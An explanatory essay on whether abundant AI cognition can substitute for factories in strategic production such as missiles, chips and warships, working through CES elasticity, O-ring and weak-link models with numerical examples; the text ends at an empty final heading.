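# Can Superior AI Make Up for Missing Factories? How Intelligence and Physical Capital Combine in Strategic Production

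## Two models of how AI and factories combine

Strategic production is the making of goods on which a state's military or industrial strength depends, such as missiles, warships, computer chips and power plants. It requires physical capital, meaning durable things like factories, machine tools, robots and power plants. It also requires working out what to build and how, and AI systems do a growing part of that work. AI cognition means the design, planning, control and research that AI systems do, measured by what it achieves rather than by the chips it runs on. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far a country with plenty of AI cognition can do without factories.

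Suppose two countries make equally good missiles. Country A has ten plants and country B has forty of the same kind. With ordinary engineers, each plant makes 100 missiles a year, so A makes 1,000 and B makes 4,000. Now suppose A gets far better AI designers and planners than B has.

On the substitution model, A's AI can make up for the missing plants. It redesigns the missile to use fewer machined parts, reschedules the lines, finds a faster way to cure the rocket motors, and gets 400 missiles a year out of each plant. A then matches B's output with a quarter of the factories, and even better AI would raise A's output above B's, with no upper limit.

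In the complements model, intelligence and factories are useful only together. Suppose A's plants have been running at 70 percent of what their machines can physically do, with the rest lost to breakdowns, scrap and waiting. Perfect planning would recover all of that loss and raise A's output to about 1,430 missiles. A smarter AI could not raise it further, so A would still make little more than a third of B's 4,000.

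Chips and ships follow the same pattern. Under substitution, A's AI gets many more working chips from each lithography machine (the tool that prints circuits on silicon) and cuts the number of months each hull spends in dry dock. Under complementarity, these gains soon run out because, for example, a dry dock can hold only one hull at a time.

### The economics behind the two predictions

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. Both models have the form Y = F(K, C), where Y is output, K is physical capital and C is AI cognition. They differ in the marginal product of cognition, which is the extra output from one more unit of cognition while K stays the same. If the inputs are good substitutes, that marginal product falls slowly or not at all. If they are strong complements, it is large while A's plants still lose time and close to zero once they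 run at full capacity. In that case, better AI also raises the marginal product of a plant, so A loses more output for each factory it lacks. An eleventh plant adds 100 missiles a year under ordinary engineers and about 143 under perfect planning. Plant has then become the binding input, meaning the one where a small increase would raise output most.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If cognition becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to machinery, firms raise the ratio of cognition to machinery by about 20 percent with a σ of 2, but by only about 5 percent with a σ of 0.5. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the CES function, a standard formula that keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs,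 only complements put a finite ceiling on output when one input grows without limit. The missile plants, with their hard limit of 1,430, are an extreme case. With a σ of 0.5, output would approach a ceiling without reaching it.

Computers are an example of σ below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell faster than firms found uses for it. If computers were a good substitute for everything else, their share should have risen. But the figure compares computers with all other inputs together, so it is weak evidence about missile plants in particular.

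An AI could replace every engineer in A without replacing any presses or furnaces. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates these two kinds of replacement in a growth model where output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Human thinking H and AI thinking first combine into a total, G, which then combines with physical capital K. AI may start as a tool for people and end up replacing them in every essential task, but that change happens inside G, and G and physical capital remain complements throughout. This complementarity is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it explains why evidence that AI can do engineers' jobs does not show whether it can replace factories.

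### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does not help much once it is out of planes. The AI he imagines is millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing machines through a computer. Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He finds it just as implausible that the system would add very little.

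Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent unpredictability, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. A shortage of factories is not among them. The closest item is the speed of the outside world, under which he mentions hardware. He is writing mostly about medicine, poverty and government, so anyone who applies his question to strategic production has to add physical capital to the list.

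Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modeled the idea mathematically for research. In one example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, and the bottlenecks between tasks are about as strong as estimates for the median scientific field suggest. Infinitely productive machines would then make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because researchers would still do the rest of the work at their old pace. If AI did only half of the machines' work, and telescopes, particle accelerators and other equipment did the other half as before, infinitely productive AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

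If AI also automates 90 percent of the researchers' tasks, the limit jumps to 225, but that figure assumes the telescopes and accelerators also improve indefinitely. If half of the machine work stays as it is, the same formula gives about 18. So even in research, the amount of physical equipment that doesn't improve can change the limit more than tenfold.

### Fixed plants and new plants

Much of the dispute depends on Amodei's "on what timescale." In the short run, A is limited to its ten existing plants and their current layouts, but in the long run it can redesign them and build others. The length of the short run depends on lead time, the wait between ordering a plant and being able to use it. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, put the average lead time at 25.6 months for manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million. At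 that pace, A would fight the first two years of a war with roughly the plants it had on the first day.

AI could still help those plants produce more. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, points to the tricks that factory workers use but can't write down. Hardly any rival can match the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines, and Smith argues that no single Zeiss employee knows how to make them. If workers wore recording equipment and sensors covered the shop floor, AI might pick out such tricks and test improvements very quickly. This is a conjecture, and Smith gives no measurement of how much output it would add. The gain would be largest in countries whose plants lag well behind the best, and would shrink as plants approach the limits of their machines.

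Substitution gets easier with time, so a low σ over one year and a much higher σ over ten can both be correct for the same industry. Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at a low and constant 0.3, but they let firms switch a task from workers to machines when machines become cheap enough. This makes the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole higher than 0.3. Amodei similarly expects intelligence to be heavily constrained by the other inputs at first, and then to find more and more ways around them. A's AI cannot make its existing mixers hold more rocket propellant next month, but over five years it might design a motor that a converted car-parts plant can make.

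### AI cognition needs factories too

AI runs on chips in data centres, which Smith calls "good old physical capital", but the analysis so far has assumed that A's lead in AI requires none. Chips come from some of the most demanding factories in the world, and data centres need power stations. If a country has a quarter of its rival's industry, its AI may depend on the same scarce inputs as its missiles, or on imports that a rival can cut off.

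AI depends only partly on physical capital. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) measures the stock of AI as the speed of the hardware, times the share of it in use, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms, once found, need no new factories or equipment. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while the computation that a dollar of chips buys doubles about every two years. At those rates, A could do at least four times as much thinking after two years on the chips it already owns.

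Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) treats chips and robots as ordinary capital goods that an automated economy makes along with everything else. Binder finds that they take up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth much. This is reassuring for an economy that can make or buy them, but not for a country that cannot get advanced chips at any price.

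### Who holds which view

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, state the complements model most plainly. They divide production into a physical part, which acts on the world, and an intelligence part, which makes the action less wasteful. Smarter controllers can raise a car plant's throughput and cut its scrap, but mechanical limits, safety and the balance of work along the line cap the gain. Once there is enough intelligence to run the machines at their limits, more adds nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation.

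Their conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that σ between the physical and intelligence parts is below 1. Nobody had measured this quantity, so they borrow an estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing. The second is that machinery grows slowly. US capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, while the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. They argue that physical inputs are effectively stationary compared with AI.

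Jones and Tonetti also stress complements, but in their model the scarce input is work that only people can do. This limits output however productive machines become at everything else. Kording and Marinescu's model fits A's missile problem better, because A is short of factories rather than people.

On the other side, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output in stages. AI first directs human workers, which they guess could multiply output about tenfold, and later runs robot factories that build more robot factories. Their tenfold figure comes closest to a claim that A could overtake B before A has built anything. But part of that gain comes from office workers moving into manual jobs, and a second shift helps only if there are machines for it to use. They present the whole note as rough.

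Binder instead asks how fast an economy without human labour could reproduce its own factories, assuming that AI can do humans' cognitive work and therefore control robots. He estimates that output could double roughly every year. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, so a ton of steel takes the same electricity and machinery however good the AI is.

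Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists can justify mild growth forecasts by treating intelligence and physical inputs as complements, while AI experts can justify explosive ones by treating them as substitutes. Binder's forecast does not fit this division. With fixed production methods, his model allows no substitution between inputs, which makes it stricter on this point than theirs, and its growth comes from adding factories. He argues that industry is limited today because nobody can manufacture workers to staff additional plants, and that AI with robots would remove this limit.

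Much of the disagreement is therefore about two separate questions. Kording and Marinescu mostly ask what more intelligence adds when physical capital barely grows. Binder asks how quickly physical capital could grow if machines did all the work. When economists take up Binder's question, their answers are closer to his. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, concludes that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically. Jones and Tonetti's own model also produces explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task. Whether automation will get that far, and how soon, remains in dispute.

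In the first years after such AI arrives, Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods to rise. Total production would take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools needed to make them would be scarce at first. Later, at one doubling a year, a two-year head start would let A grow fourfold, enough to close the gap between its ten plants and B's forty. But this would work only if B did not grow during those two years, and A would first have to get through the slow build-up with the factories it already has.

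## How the elasticity of substitution sets the value of more intelligence

Until country A can build new plants, the worth of its better AI depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu calculate output with the CES function:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is physical input (the combined work of machines and manual workers), and I is intelligence input (human and AI thinking). P and I are index numbers that equal 1 at some starting point, so I = 10 means ten times as much useful thinking as at the start. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical input matters relative to intelligence. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and it converts to the elasticity through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). For example, ρ = −1 gives σ = 0.5, and ρ = 0.5 gives σ = 2.

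With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the function simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). P and I both start at 1, so each term in the denominator is 0.5 and output is 1. A tenfold rise in intelligence shrinks the second term to 0.05 and raises output to 1.82. Another tenfold rise shrinks it to 0.005 but raises output only to 1.98. The physical term stays at 0.5 however much intelligence grows, so output never exceeds 2.

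With σ = 2, the function becomes Y = (0.5√P + 0.5√I)². The intelligence term now adds directly to output, so output can keep growing as I rises even if P stays fixed. A hundredfold rise in I gives (0.5 + 5)², or about 30 times the original output.

The boundary between these cases is σ = 1, where the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas product P^τ × I^(1−τ). Output has no ceiling, and each doubling of intelligence multiplies it by the same factor, which is 1.41 if τ is 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this case to research, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive work and 0.3 on physical inputs. If laboratories and equipment stop growing, cognitive effort has to grow about 43 percent faster to advance technology at the same pace as if research needed no physical inputs.

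### How high the ceiling is

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so (1 − τ)I^ρ approaches zero as I grows without limit. Output then approaches a ceiling of Y = (τP^ρ)^(1/ρ) = τ^(1/ρ) × P. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), the ceiling with P = 1 is τ^(−σ/(1−σ)). The table shows output for several values of σ, with P = 1 and τ = 0.5.

| σ | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
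| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

How much intelligence can add therefore varies widely even when the two inputs are complements. At a σ of 0.5, more intelligence can at most double output, while at 0.9 it can multiply output by up to 512. Nobody would get near 512 in practice, because reaching even half of it takes about seven billion times the original intelligence. For a hundredfold rise in intelligence, output at a σ of 0.9 is much closer to output at 1 than to output at 0.5, so whether σ is nearer 0.5 or 0.9 matters more to A than whether it is above or below 1.

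Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same calculation for AI research on a fixed stock of chips. It cites economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. Unlimited thinking could speed up research by at most about 2 times if ρ is −1.2, and by at most about 100 times if ρ is −0.15.

The ceiling also depends on the weight τ. At σ = 0.6, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 2.8 to 11.2. For a real industry, the useful version of τ is s, the share of income that physical inputs earn today. If markets pay each input what it contributes, unlimited intelligence can multiply today's output by at most s^(−σ/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5 and physical inputs earning 70 percent, output can rise by at most 43 percent, the same as for A's missile plants when they ran at 70 percent of what their machines could do. If physical inputs earn 90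 percent, the limit falls to 11 percent. Even with a σ of 0.9, output in that industry could rise to at most 2.6 times today's level. So a forecast for the whole economy, much of which is office work, can greatly overstate the possible gain for a foundry or a shipyard.

The research group Epoch AI used the CES function to estimate what would happen to the US economy if AI automated all work that can be done remotely, which it put at 34 percent of job tasks. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, most of them digital, GDP roughly doubles at a σ of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at a σ of 10. At the lower value, extra remote work alone could raise output to only about 1.5 times its original level. The rest of the doubling comes from assuming that half of the displaced remote workers move into jobs that AI can't yet do. In A, this would mean moving redundant engineers to the shop floor,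 which helps only if there are machines for them to run, and Epoch AI's formula doesn't include machines.

### Ten plants against forty

Let P = 1 stand for A's ten plants and P = 4 for B's forty. Suppose A's AI gives it I = 10, B has I = 2, and τ is 0.5 for both. At σ = 0.5, A produces 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82 and B produces 1/(0.125 + 0.25) = 2.67, so B produces more although A has five times its intelligence. At σ = 2, A produces more, with 4.33 against B's 2.91.

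A produces more than B once σ rises above about 0.84, so A can win even when the inputs are complements. The exact threshold depends on the numbers in the example. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the country with the larger product of P and I produces more, and A's product is 10 against B's 8. If A's I were 8 instead, the threshold would be exactly σ = 1.

As σ falls, the intelligence A needs to match B rises steeply. A needs an I of 5.8 at σ = 2, 8 at σ = 1 and about 17 at σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.6, the value in Kording and Marinescu's main simulations, A needs about 228, or 114 times as much as B has. At σ = 0.5 no amount is enough, because A's output cannot exceed 2 and B produces 2.67.

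B can also improve its AI. At σ = 0.5, doubling B's intelligence from 2 to 4 raises its output by 50 percent, from 2.67 to 4, while doubling A's intelligence from 10 to 20 raises A's output by less than 5 percent. Strong complementarity therefore makes A's lead in AI fragile, because B gains far more from catching up than A gains from pulling further ahead. A would gain more from building ten more plants, which would raise its output from 1.82 to 3.33. At σ = 2, A does better to improve its AI, because doubling its intelligence raises output from 4.33 to 7.49, while doubling its plants raises it only to 5.24.

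The two cases also differ in how much of A's income goes to physical inputs, which is 91 percent at σ = 0.5 and 24 percent at σ = 2. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, which assumes the inputs are complements, forecasts that physical capital's share of income will rise toward 100 percent once AI can do all essential work. If factories and machines earned a shrinking share as AI became abundant, that would be evidence against a low σ.

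### Inside the intelligence and physical sectors

Kording and Marinescu nest two further functions inside the main one. In the physical sector, machinery and workers combine to make P, with an elasticity of 0.6. In the intelligence sector, AI capital and workers combine to make I:

I = [α^(1−ρ_I) × K_I^ρ_I + (1 − α)^(1−ρ_I) × L_I^ρ_I]^(θ/ρ_I)

K_I is AI capital, L_I is the number of people doing intelligence work, and α is the share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over. The exponent ρ_I corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2.2, so one intelligence task replaces another fairly easily. People move freely between the intelligence and physical sectors, and more of them end up in physical work as AI takes over more intelligence tasks.

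The remaining symbol, θ, lets intelligence grow more slowly than the AI capital behind it. Once AI does every intelligence task, the function becomes I = K_I^θ. Kording and Marinescu set θ at 0.94, an estimate of how output grows with size in professional services such as law and consulting. At that value, a hundredfold increase in AI capital gives 76 times as much intelligence, compared with 16 times at 0.6, the lowest value they try.

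The benefit of more AI can thus shrink in two ways. Extra intelligence adds less and less output when the sectors are complementary, and extra AI capital adds less and less intelligence when θ is below 1. Kording and Marinescu call both saturation, but only complementarity puts a ceiling on output. At σ = 2 and τ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI capital multiplies output by 30 if θ is 1 and by 6 if θ is 0.6, and more AI capital would raise output further in either case. When σ is below 1, a low θ slows the approach to the ceiling but doesn't lower the ceiling.

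Some AI researchers go further and suspect that intelligence itself has a maximum. Smith's essay in Noahpinion describes François Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill, and that this efficiency has an upper bound. It also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect that in many tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance already limits trained people about as much as it would limit any machine. If the thinking needed to run a factory has such a limit, I stops growing and A's output has a ceiling even at σ = 2. Smith answers that AI could still add a great deal without being much smarter than people, because owners can copy it and it can process far more data. He suggests that it may learn to control physical processes, perhaps turbulence or plasma, whose regularities are too intricate for anyone to write down. A factory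 might gain more from a thousand competent process engineers watching a thousand machines than from a single brilliant one.

### What happens when AI doubles every six months

Kording and Marinescu first hold machinery and AI capital fixed and let AI take over a growing share of intelligence tasks. Output rises throughout, but in their main case wages rise at first and then fall because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs.

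In the next three runs, AI capital grows as well. AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, and machinery stays fixed. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold over the five years, and wages climb quickly before leveling off. If it doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold, and wages climb more slowly. The third run keeps the 24-month doubling but raises σ to 1.33. Wages fall before automation is complete, then grow slowly without limit.

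The figures from these runs are for wages, but the contest between A and B is about output. In this model, the two move together after full automation, so wages level off because output does. With the main-case values, the formula gives an output of 4.4 when all intelligence tasks are automated and AI capital is at its original level. Unlimited AI would raise output to a ceiling of 13.9, about 3.2 times as much.

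Reaching 90 percent of that ceiling takes a little over six doublings of AI capital, which is just over three years at one doubling every six months and nearly 13 years at one every 24 months. Faster AI progress makes output approach the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. If A's AI improves faster than B's, A gets an early advantage. But the ceiling is proportional to P, so B's is four times as high, and A loses its lead once B's AI has improved enough.

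Output can grow very quickly even as it approaches a ceiling. In the fast case above, it grows by nearly 40 percent a year for three years, a much larger effect than people associate with the complements model. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-time rise in the level of output, and finds that partial automation could cause a very large one-time rise even with substantial bottlenecks.

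### How far to trust the model

Kording and Marinescu's σ of 0.6, taken from US manufacturing, is a guess based on the idea that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The match is loose because much factory labour is manual, and accountants may count the software that controls a machine tool as capital. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording says that everything depends on this parameter and that economists could and should measure it.

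Other forecasters have also had to guess. Epoch AI takes its pessimistic value of 0.5 from studies of how people substitute between food and other goods. It considers values far above 1 more likely, partly because GDP fell less than many had expected when offices closed in 2020. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.5, for substitution between work tasks, and notes that estimates range from below 1 to above it. In its most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is still 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The two values of 0.5 are for different pairs of inputs, so their agreement is not evidence about missile plants.

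The results are also very sensitive to the guess for σ. Kording and Marinescu try values from 0.5 to about 0.9. With P = 1 and their τ of 0.2, the ceiling rises from 5 to almost 10 million across that range. They chose τ to illustrate wages that rise and then fall, so the 3.2-fold limit above is an example and not a forecast.

Their other evidence for saturation is indirect. They point out that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people just below them, that research productivity has been falling for decades, and that information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak. Early chatbots saved Danish users about 3 percent of their time. All this fits the complements model, but none of it comes from a setting where machinery stayed fixed while intelligence rose. It also fits a model with a high σ and a low θ, in which output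 has no ceiling.

The ceiling holds only while P stays fixed. Trammell and Korinek confirm that a complement in fixed supply eventually halts growth, but a country can build more factories. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, people respond to a scarcity of machines by saving and building more, so physical capital and cognition grow at the same rate in the long run. The ceiling then rises as fast as the country can add factories.

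AI might also raise P without new plants. Kording and Marinescu's full function has a productivity multiplier on the physical input, but they hold that multiplier at 1 throughout. If AI finds a way for each of A's presses to make twice as many parts, the multiplier doubles and so does the ceiling. Many of the gains A had under the substitution model, such as those from a faster way to cure rocket motors, could enter the formula through this multiplier even if σ is low. The model leaves out whether intelligence can keep raising the multiplier, which is at least as important as the value of σ.

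Robots raise a similar problem. A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be limited mainly by poor control software. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful and raise P along with I. Kording and Marinescu assume that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work, because robot prices fall much more slowly than AI prices. If robots do replace people there, they suggest dividing work instead into what only people can do and what machines can do. That may preserve the model's account of wages, but it doesn't help A, which would still have to obtain the robots.

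Finally, σ may not stay constant. Forethought points out that economists typically estimate it where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI forecasters apply it to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also come from changes in the number of workers, so they don't cover workers who are smarter or think faster. Studies over longer periods find higher values of σ.

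But σ could also fall as intelligence becomes abundant. A's engineers might first use AI simulations to replace most test firings of a rocket motor, which would make intelligence look like a good substitute for equipment. The remaining work would be casting and curing the propellant, where simulation can replace much less. A σ measured while simulations were replacing test firings would then overstate what a further hundredfold rise in intelligence could do.

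Forethought thinks that σ in AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, because researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and make every step of their software more efficient. It expects much smaller gains from the same effort in a washing-machine factory. On that view, A's AI labs could keep improving their AI quickly with the chips they have, but its missile plants would gain much less from that better AI.

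## Chains of essential steps: O-ring and weak-link reasoning

The CES function combines all physical input into one quantity and all thinking into another. But making a missile takes many separate steps, such as mixing, casting and curing the propellant and testing the guidance unit, and a missile that skips any of them is useless. AI will probably improve some steps much more than others. The effect on output depends on how the steps combine.

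### When the qualities of the steps multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production in which a mistake at any one step can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, malfunctioned in cold weather. Kremer's function for expected output is:

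E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, n is the number of tasks, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Each q is the quality of one task, measured as the average share of the product's full value that survives the task. A q of 0.95 may mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5 percent of its value.

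Suppose A's rocket motors go through ten steps, each with a q of 0.9. Multiplying them gives 0.35, so a plant gets about 35 good motors from every 100 it starts. If AI raises nine of the steps to 0.999, the plant gets 89. Raising the last step from 0.9 to 0.99 would then add 8.9 good motors, about 2.6 times the 3.5 it would have added before the other nine improved. AI that nearly perfects most of a process therefore makes improving the remaining step more valuable, whether a person or a machine performs it.

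Errors do more damage in longer processes. With 500 steps, a q of 0.999 at each step preserves 61 percent of the product's value, while a q of 0.99 preserves less than 1 percent. Chips go through hundreds of steps, so a country with slightly worse process control could get almost nothing out of the same machines.

Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace quality with quantity inside one chain, since two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one. But the firm can run more copies of the chain. If B has forty plants and gets 35 good motors per 100 starts, it makes as many good motors as fourteen flawless plants would. A has only ten plants, so even with perfect production it would make fewer than B unless B's yield fell to 25 percent or less.

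No q can exceed 1, so perfect AI could multiply A's output by at most 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If A already got 90 good motors out of 100, it could gain at most 11 percent. The O-ring argument for AI is therefore strongest for products that factories have barely learned to make, such as a new missile or an advanced chip.

Better quality also makes it worthwhile to use more machines, because workers who make fewer mistakes waste less machine time. With ten tasks and an α of one third, a 1 percent improvement at every task raises output by about 10 percent if capital stays fixed, and by 16 percent if firms can add more. Kremer cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China with the same equipment. That comparison is of work per person, so it doesn't show that skill replaced looms.

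Kremer also considers processes where workers check the product between steps and stop work on defective ones. In the ten-step example, a plant without checks performs about 29 operations for each good motor. Perfect checks after every step would cut this to about 19. AI inspection could free a lot of machine time, mostly at the later steps. The plant would still have to start 2.9 motors for each good one, so inspection would not help a plant that is short of capacity at the first step.

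### When one step limits the quantity

A may also perform every step well but be unable to perform one of them often enough. If it can make 1,000 airframes, 1,000 warheads and 1,000 motors a year but only 300 guidance units, it gets 300 missiles. Better AI on the airframe line adds no missiles until A has more guidance units. Economists call such a step a weak link, meaning an essential task whose low output limits total output. Kremer's function has no weak links in this sense, because a 1 percent improvement at any step raises output by 1 percent, however good the other steps are.

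Writers often use "O-ring" and "weak-link" interchangeably. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the O-ring theory by comparing the economy to a car that can go no faster than its most fragile part allows, which is weak-link reasoning. The difference matters for A because AI that prevents defects can raise the yield of every production line without relieving a shortage of guidance units.

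In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives supply chains during Covid-19 and the ASML machines that make computer chips as physical examples of weak links. His earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, models how a problem at one link spreads. Firms spend about half their revenue on goods from other firms, so a shortage of electricity can reduce the output of steel, then of machine tools, and then of everything made with them. The model can produce fifty-fold differences in income between countries when inputs complement one another and consumer goods easily replace one another.

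An attacker can also do great damage by breaking a single weak link. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Similarly, if all forty of B's plants buy guidance units from one supplier, A's AI might narrow the gap more by disabling that supplier's computers, which would reduce B's missile output, than by improving A's own production lines.

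### Automation as a switch to faster-improving machines

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, where firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, the output of a task is a simple sum:

Output of a task = (machine productivity × capital) + (worker productivity × labour)

A firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so it gains only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do. In US private business since 1950, machines have improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

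Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain) between 1950 and 2023. In the car industry, the sector in their study closest to missile production, a freeze in 1987 would have removed 57 percent of the growth over the following three decades. The tasks still done by people would have limited output, however much the machines improved at theirs.

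The 87 percent is a rough figure. To estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list tasks and rate them. If automation was only half as fast as the tool estimated, the measured lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. The loss also depends on σ. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the loss to 57 percent, and raising it to 0.5 increases the loss to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity fell.

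If the result is roughly right, A should expect more from AI that lets machines take over welding or inspection than from AI that improves tasks computers already do, provided A can obtain the machines.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation and research speed each other up. In their cautious case, machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher (19 percent in an earlier draft) than they would be if growth stayed constant. In their fast case, every industry's machines improve as quickly as those of the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

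Those figures come from a version dated March 2026. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead of just under 10, while the cautious case barely changes. All these forecasts are for the average American's income, and they are of little use for estimating how soon a particular country could double its missile output.

### What infinite software would add

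Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI made software infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at a σ of 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at their preferred 0.3. Both figures follow from the CES model's ceiling formula, applied to software's share of the economy.

They also apply the formula to a much larger group of tasks. If AI became infinitely productive at half of the work people do, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by 18 percent at a σ of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, it would more than triple. Conversable Economist reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula produces that result at a σ of 0.2, so the lower σ offsets the larger share of automated work.

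These calculations leave out the gains better software can bring to other tasks. They also assume that people whose work AI takes over stay where they are, although many would do something else.

### How freed time improves the remaining steps

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, examine how that freed time is used within a single job. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's function. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

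Suppose a technician spends one hour on each of ten steps and achieves a q of 0.9 at each, and that doubling the time on a step halves the errors. If AI takes over five steps and does them only as well as the technician did, the technician can spend two hours on each of the other five, raising their q to 0.95. The plant then gets 46 good motors per 100 starts instead of 35. It would gain slightly even if the AI's q were only 0.86.

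AI can therefore ease a bottleneck without being used on that step, but only where quality depends on workers' attention. A technician with more time may find more cracks in the propellant, but the propellant takes just as long to cure.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes what they gain from automating another. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which production is a fixed sequence of steps and the firm must complete every one. If AI performs several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last result. Adding a step to the run saves a check but makes it more likely that some step will fail. A firm can therefore gain by giving AI a step that a person would do better, because this avoids interrupting the run.

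Small improvements in AI may then do little until AI becomes reliable enough for long runs and the firm reorganizes all at once. If AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes a run of five steps 59 percent of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it completes the run 95 percent of the time. *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar delay for a different reason. Workers keep doing some tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks that AI can't do. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing, and automating the rest adds more.

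There is some evidence that firms already use AI for runs of consecutive steps. Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of work processes with data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude. AI did neighbouring steps together much more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step if it also did the steps next to it. The data are mostly about office work, where AI can easily redo a failed report. On a missile line, a failed run may destroy a motor casing and use up several days of machine time, so AI would have to be more reliable to make long unchecked runs worthwhile.

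### Whether people will remain the weak link

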